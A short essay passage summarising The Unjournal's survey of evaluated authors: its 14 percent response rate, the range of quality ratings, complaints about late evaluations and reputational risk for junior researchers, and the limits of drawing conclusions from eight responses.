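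The Unjournal's *Authors on Unjournal evaluations* (2026) reports that only 8 of at least 57 evaluated authors, or about 14 percent, answered its survey. Their ratings of the evaluations' quality, compared with other feedback they had received, ranged from 30 to 90 on a scale of 0 to 100, with a mean of about 59 and a median of about 51. Most rated the organisation's communication 9 or 10 out of 10, but one gave it a 3 after a difficult exchange in which the criticism didn't change the author's mind.

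The most common complaint was that evaluations came too late. Some authors received them after a journal had accepted the paper, so they could make only cosmetic changes even if they agreed with the criticism. This supports contacting authors early, but a critic who shares a draft of a post about published work will often be too late for the same reason. Another author thought one of the evaluators didn't know the subfield well enough.

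Others worried about their reputations. One pointed out that ordinary peer review is also a lot of work, but it ends in a publication that impresses people, and journals rarely publish the harshest reports. An Unjournal evaluation offers no such reward, and a bad one stays online. The Unjournal answers that unbiased evaluations can't systematically push readers' opinions in one direction. That may be true on average, but a junior researcher can lose more from one bad evaluation than she gains from a good one. The Unjournal concedes that its argument may be less persuasive for people early in their careers, and lets them ask it to delay publishing an evaluation.

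The survey measures how authors felt. They may well give a low rating to an accurate evaluation of a weak paper, and kindness could easily raise ratings. We also can't infer much from eight responses about the authors who didn't answer. The Unjournal suspects that authors with strong feelings in either direction were the most likely to respond.

One author's response is more informative than the ratings. They said they probably wouldn't revise the paper, but that the evaluations had "prompted significant original work", which went into their published reply. Someone who checked only whether the paper had changed would miss that work.
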